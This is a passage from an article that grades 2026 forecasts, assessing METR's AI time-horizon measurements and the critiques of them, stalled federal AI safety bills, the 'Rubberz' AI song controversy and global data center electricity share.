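The literal reading is much easier to satisfy, because a model's success rate varies among tasks of the same length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model that averages only 25 or 30 percent success on 16-hour tasks may therefore still complete some of them every time. That could already have been true of Opus 4.5 when Samuel made her forecast.

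Judging by two results from the spring, the literal version very likely came true well before November. In April, METR published early findings from MirrorCode, a benchmark on which AI agents completed some coding tasks that would take people weeks, including rebuilding a 16,000-line program. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites Anthropic's report that Mythos Preview completed two of three AI research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours. Neither account gives the share of attempts that succeeded, so the results are not quite proof on Samuel's terms, but Vox could hardly grade the forecast as wrong on either reading.

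### Criticism of time horizons

Many of the objections concern METR's figures for how long the tasks take people. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a writer on the forum LessWrong, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in these times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but the horizons of individual models were less stable. Taking account of people who tried a task and failed made the horizons 28 to 47 percent longer. A consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two human testers would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

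METR accepts most of this. In January METR (2026) published a note by one of the original paper's main authors, who wrote that he did not know whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He defended leaving out failed attempts, saying that testers often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. He mainly replied that the slope of the trend matters more than any one model's score, and that errors in human times hardly affect the slope when task lengths vary by a factor of about 10,000. This defends the graph well but helps less with Samuel's forecast, which is about a fixed level of 16 hours. GPT-6 Astra still passes that level if the errors in the new suite are no larger than in the old one, since dividing its 40 hours by 2.3 gives about 17.

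A systematic error in estimating how long tasks take humans could distort the slope as well. Most of the long tasks have no measured human times, and the note's author credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that such an error would give a false picture of how much progress accelerated in 2025. Faisal reports that human times in the November suite are still mostly estimates.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned the shape of METR's curve, which assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian dropped that assumption and recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks. Difficulty barely rose between two and 30 minutes, and rose steadily elsewhere. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.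 METR's assumption may have exaggerated the acceleration since 2023, because GPT-4 started that period at under four minutes and later models passed through the easy range. The assumption matters less for the step from five hours to 16, where it is close to what Fithian found. METR had already acknowledged in its note that a more flexible curve would be better for some purposes, but its suite had too few tasks to support one, and it wanted a method that people could easily understand.

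Another objection is that METR's tasks are unlike most real work. METR's follow-up research found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. Its tasks also suit a newcomer with no background knowledge, and an employee who knows the project would finish many of them faster. AI companies train their models extensively on problems that a computer can grade, like METR's tasks, so the scores may overstate how well the models do on other work. METR says an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs, which supports Samuel's caveat.

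Company data suggest that the gap is large. Faisal reports that the author and investor Ramez Naam calculated horizons from OpenAI and Google DeepMind figures on real tasks. At an 80 percent success rate, he got about nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's graph gave results 33 and 41 times longer. That success rate is stricter than the one in Samuel's forecast, so the results do not contradict it, but they are a strong reason not to treat a 16-hour horizon as two days of ordinary office work.

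METR responded in November by adding tasks that require judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the new tasks but said much more work was needed. METR still has too few of these tasks to estimate how fast AI is improving at this kind of work.

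## The forecasts on AI law, an AI number one song and data center electricity

Sigal Samuel gave a 90 percent chance that Congress would not pass, and President Trump would not sign, "any comprehensive federal legislation primarily focused on AI safety", a higher probability than she gave her forecast about AI's progress. As of December 6, 2026, there is no sign of such a law, so her forecast will almost certainly come true. Umair Irfan's forecast that data centers would use less than 3 percent of the world's electricity also looks safe. Bryan Walsh's forecast that an AI-generated song would top the Billboard Hot 100 will probably turn out to be wrong.

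### A federal AI safety law

Samuel argued in Vox that nobody agreed on what a national AI framework should contain. The White House wanted one to replace state regulation, and its attempt to ban state rules was unpopular even among Republicans. Technology companies were mostly lobbying for looser rules, so the White House had little reason to push for strict ones. She thought Congress might still pass narrower AI provisions, such as on national defense, and her forecast allows for that.

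The fight over preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law, was already under way. According to the legal institute LawAI, a moratorium proposed in summer 2025 would have eliminated every state law aimed specifically at AI and replaced them with almost nothing. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that Republicans later tried to add a similar block to the annual defense bill but gave up after state lawmakers, parents, unions and faith leaders objected. Trump then issued the December 2025 executive order that Samuel cites, which called for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

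In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", while leaving states some authority. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* also describes a Senate Republican proposal from the same week. The proposal included a Department of Energy program to study the risks of the most advanced AI, such as loss of control and use as a weapon by adversaries.

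In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first serious bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. One safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). LawAI, which said the draft was widely disliked, opposed it as written but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

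The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the parts of the draft about the Commerce Department. On July 23 Obernolte and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, introduced the result as the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). The bill would require the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report critical incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. According to a press release on Capitol Releases, the new version narrowed the preemption of state law and was endorsed by the advocacy group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the June draft.

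That was more agreement than Samuel had expected, but it did not produce a law. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills got through committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17. One of the bills had the same kinds of transparency, incident-reporting and audit rules as the FRONTIER Act.

The Senate was no closer. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had a safety bill, John Kennedy of Louisiana was about to introduce one requiring an AI "kill switch", and Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of the three. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender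 (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported the same day that Trump still opposed regulation. Two weeks later the Senate's bipartisan talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that senators could even introduce a joint bill before the election.

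### Why the White House accord does not count

On September 29, the day Everett and Gold's article appeared, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration now calls all AI "Super Intelligence", a change the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) discusses in *What's In A Name?*. On December 3, Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

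Some of this resembles the FRONTIER Act, which also relies on outside audits. But Samuel's forecast is about legislation, which requires both houses of Congress to pass the same text. Congress did not vote on the accord, and a company that breaks a voluntary promise does not violate an AI safety statute. Executive orders don't count either, because they tell federal agencies how to use powers that Congress has already granted, and the next president can revoke them.

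The accord weakens Samuel's argument that there was little incentive for the White House to push for safety requirements, since the White House negotiated some. She was still right that it would not seek a strict law, and the accord may have made such a law seem less urgent.

### "Comprehensive" and "primarily"

Samuel does not define either word in her headline. She partly clarifies them in her explanation, where she describes the kind of law she has in mind as one "requiring AI companies to implement safety plans". The table applies her wording to the main proposals.

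| Proposal | Primarily about AI safety? | Comprehensive? | Last known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Doubtful | Yes | Draft, partly reworked into the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes | Probably | Not on the House floor by mid-September |
| Kennedy's kill switch bill | Yes | No | No vote scheduled in September |
| Right to sue over sexual deepfakes | No | No | Passed the Senate in January |
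| White House accord | Yes | Not legislation | Companies putting it into practice |

The Great American AI Act is the hardest to classify. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) describes a broad draft that also covers workforce development, AI literacy and international standards. That breadth makes it comprehensive but harder to call primarily a safety bill. The FRONTIER Act is plainly about safety but may not be comprehensive, since Franklin said it focuses on only a handful of companies. It should still count by Samuel's own description, because it would require those companies to have safety frameworks.

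The deepfake bill in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) is an easier case. It would let victims of sexually explicit AI forgeries sue the people who make or distribute them. Even if it became law in December, Samuel's forecast would stand, because the bill deals with only one type of misuse.

The most likely route for a last-minute law is the annual defense bill, which Congress usually finishes in December. By mid-October the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). If leaders attached a few rules on military AI, Samuel would clearly be right. If they attached the whole FRONTIER Act, Vox would have to decide whether "primarily" applies to the AI section or the entire defense bill. It would be strange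 to grade her correct just because Congress had put a national AI safety regime inside a larger bill.

The forecast would also be hard to score if Congress passed a bill in the last days of December and Trump signed or vetoed it in January. Read literally, the headline's forecast is that Congress will not pass such a law *and* that Trump will not sign it, so passage alone would make it wrong. Samuel more likely meant that no bill would become law.

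None of this is likely to produce a major AI law in 2026. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes lawmakers already planning for the Congress that convenes in January, while the current bills are still waiting. In a Quinnipiac poll, 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, so public demand is not the obstacle. A major bill would need to pass both chambers in under four weeks and then win over a president who has resisted regulation. Samuel's 90 percent forecast was well judged, and if it proves correct, her Brier penalty will be only 0.01.

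### An AI-generated number one

Walsh gave a 60 percent chance that "at least one primarily AI-generated song" would reach number one on the Billboard Hot 100, the main American singles chart. His definition is much more careful than Samuel's. An AI system must generate the core of the music, meaning the melody or arrangement and a substantial share of the vocals or instruments. The creators must acknowledge this, or someone must credibly report it. An AI-made track with some human polishing qualifies, but a song by people who used AI only for mastering or one synthesizer sound does not.

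His precedent was "Walk My Walk" by Breaking Rust, an AI act that topped Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart in November 2025. That chart counts only paid downloads in a single genre, as the prediction-market page Mantic also points out. Few people still buy downloads, so a few thousand purchases in a week can be enough to reach number one. Topping the Hot 100, which covers every genre and combines streams, radio play and sales, is much harder. It normally takes millions of listeners, and a song that spreads online still needs radio play. It also competes with stars whose fans can send a new release straight to number one, as Ariana Grande's did in June (KSFR's *Ariana Grande's new song debuts at No. 1, keeping a streak alive* (2026)).

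Walsh knew that distribution was the main barrier, but he thought novelty might overcome it because AI songs are quick and cheap to make and some would go viral. He also cited a report from the streaming service Deezer that a third of tracks uploaded each day were AI-generated. By August, Deezer's figure was about 44 percent, according to KOTA's *Music industry fends off flood of AI music ‘stealing’ the charts* (2026), which describes it as a share of downloads rather than uploads.

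The number of uploads is a poor guide to whether an AI song will chart, though, because most uploaded songs get almost no listeners. Improve the News' *Will a publicly identified AI-generated song chart on the Billboard Hot 100* reports that Oliver Schusser of Apple Music said in April that AI music made up less than 0.5 percent of usage on the service. That small share could still include a major hit.

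Other forecasters were more skeptical. In an undated snapshot of Metaculus' *Will an AI-created song chart in the top 20*, 911 forecasters put the chance of an AI song reaching the Hot 100's top 20 before 2027 at 26 percent. Every number one is also in the top 20, so their probability for Walsh's event should be lower still. A personal forecasting page, *No fully AI-generated song will reach #1 on the Billboard Hot 100*, gave a 75 percent chance that no such song would reach number one in 2026. Its definition is stricter than Walsh's because AI must generate all of the vocals, lyrics and music, but that explains only part of the gap between its implied 25 percent and Walsh's 60 percent.

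### How close an AI song came

AI songs went viral in 2026, as Walsh expected. In June, *The 'Puerto Rico Song' Is the Song of the Summer* (Wexler, 2026) described an AI-made track that had become an internet obsession. The best documented chart hit is "Rubberz", by the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin, which had risen to number 58 on the Hot 100 by early August. Stereogum's *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Is The First AI-Generated* (2026) calls it the first AI-generated song to make the chart.

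Flexin and his producer, Purps On The Beat, denied that AI had generated the song. Another producer, Medasin, then showed that he could easily reproduce its vocal style with Treblo, an AI music program formerly called Sonauto. He also found "Sonauto" in the filename of one of the audio snippets. Flexin published a video of the song's separate instrument and vocal tracks as proof that he had made it. Medasin demonstrated that software can extract such tracks from a finished recording, and Flexin eventually deleted the video.

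Treblo then released a tool for detecting its own output. When Stereogum tried it on "Rubberz", the result was "Very likely Treblo". The company says the tool wrongly flags fewer than one song in 10,000. Treblo benefits from being linked to a hit, so its claim alone would not be enough evidence, but the filename and Medasin's reconstruction also support the result. Under Walsh's rule, credible reporting counts when the creators deny using AI, so "Rubberz" would probably have qualified if it had reached number one, but it only reached number 58.

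Nothing suggests that an AI-generated song has topped the Hot 100 since. Reaching number 58 made news, and a number one would have been a much bigger story. Only three weekly charts after December 6 are dated 2026, and Christmas songs have taken over the top of the chart every December in recent years. The forecast will very likely fail, which would add a Brier penalty of 0.36.

In South Korea, an AI-generated ballad led the chart of the music service Melon for three straight days in November, according to The Korea Daily's *'0 Copyright Fee' AI Track Claims #1 on Melon Chart* (2026). Melon is a single service, so the song did not need radio play or sales elsewhere. The result supports Walsh's view that listeners will embrace AI music, but his forecast was about a chart that is harder to top.

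Billboard's policy was another risk. Saving Country Music's *Billboard Must Address AI on the Charts NOW* complained that the company had not dealt with AI songs directly, although it could ban them, label them or give them a separate chart. Metaculus lists a November 2025 blog post saying that Billboard had blocked an AI song from the Hot 100. Both accounts could be true if Billboard acted on one song without adopting a general rule. "Rubberz" got onto the chart, so Billboard evidently had no effective ban on AI music by the summer, at least for songs whose makers denied using AI.

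Walsh's 60 percent estimate was too high even without hindsight. He reasoned that if something can go viral, "it eventually will", which is an argument about the long run. For his 2026 forecast to come true, an AI song had to go from topping a small download chart to beating every other song in the country within 12 months.

### Data centers and the world's electricity

Irfan gave an 80 percent chance that global data center electricity demand would stay below 3 percent of total electricity in 2026. He started from an International Energy Agency (IEA) estimate that data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours (415 billion kilowatt-hours) in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's electricity.

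Those two figures imply a world total of about 27,700 terawatt-hours (415 divided by 0.015). Three percent of that is 830, so data centers would have had to double their consumption in two years, or grow about 41 percent a year. The extra 415 terawatt-hours equal the output of roughly 47 large nuclear reactors running nonstop throughout 2026.

The true threshold is higher, because electricity use outside data centers is growing too. If total demand grows by 3 percent a year, the 3 percent threshold will be about 880 terawatt-hours in 2026. The table shows the results of different data center growth rates under that assumption.

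| Annual data center growth, 2024–2026 | Use in 2026 | Share of world electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 521 TWh | 1.8% |
| 20% | 598 TWh | 2.0% |
| 30% | 701 TWh | 2.4% |
| 40% | 813 TWh | 2.8% |
| 46% | 885 TWh | 3.0% |

The first row is close to the trend before the forecast. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the source of Irfan's figures, the IEA found that data centers' electricity consumption had grown by about 12 percent a year since 2017. Its central projection for 2030 was about 945 terawatt-hours, just under 3 percent of the world total, so it expected data centers to still be below Irfan's threshold four years after his deadline. Even if growth had tripled to 36 percent a year, the share in 2026 would be about 2.6 percent.

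Irfan gave sensible reasons, though his forecast hardly needed them. He cited component shortages and local opposition, noting that only 44 percent of Americans would want a data center nearby. He also noted that new power plants would increase the total and hold down data centers' share of it. Local opposition can slow construction in American towns, but it affects a worldwide figure less than the difficulty of doubling so large an industry in two years.

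One reason for caution was the IEA's *Electricity 2024*, published two years before Irfan's forecast, which projected between 620 and 1,050 terawatt-hours for 2026, with a central estimate of just over 800. Those numbers included cryptocurrency mining, and the agency's later estimate for 2024 made the upper end look unrealistic, but they still show how uncertain the measurements are. Companies do not publish complete figures, so the IEA has to estimate consumption from equipment sales and other data.

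Still, 80 percent was too cautious. A probability of 95 percent or more would have been easy to defend and would have cut the Brier penalty for a correct forecast from 0.04 to 0.0025 or less.

Irfan does not say whose estimate should settle the forecast, or whether "total electricity" means consumption or generation. Generation is larger because power lines lose some electricity on the way to users, so using it would make the forecast even safer. Counting cryptocurrency mining as data center use would raise the share. The IEA published its 2024 estimate in April 2025, so on a similar schedule its 2026 estimate would come out in spring 2027. Vox will have to grade the forecast on December 31 without full-year data, but the margin is wide enough that Vox could reasonably call the forecast correct instead of undecided.
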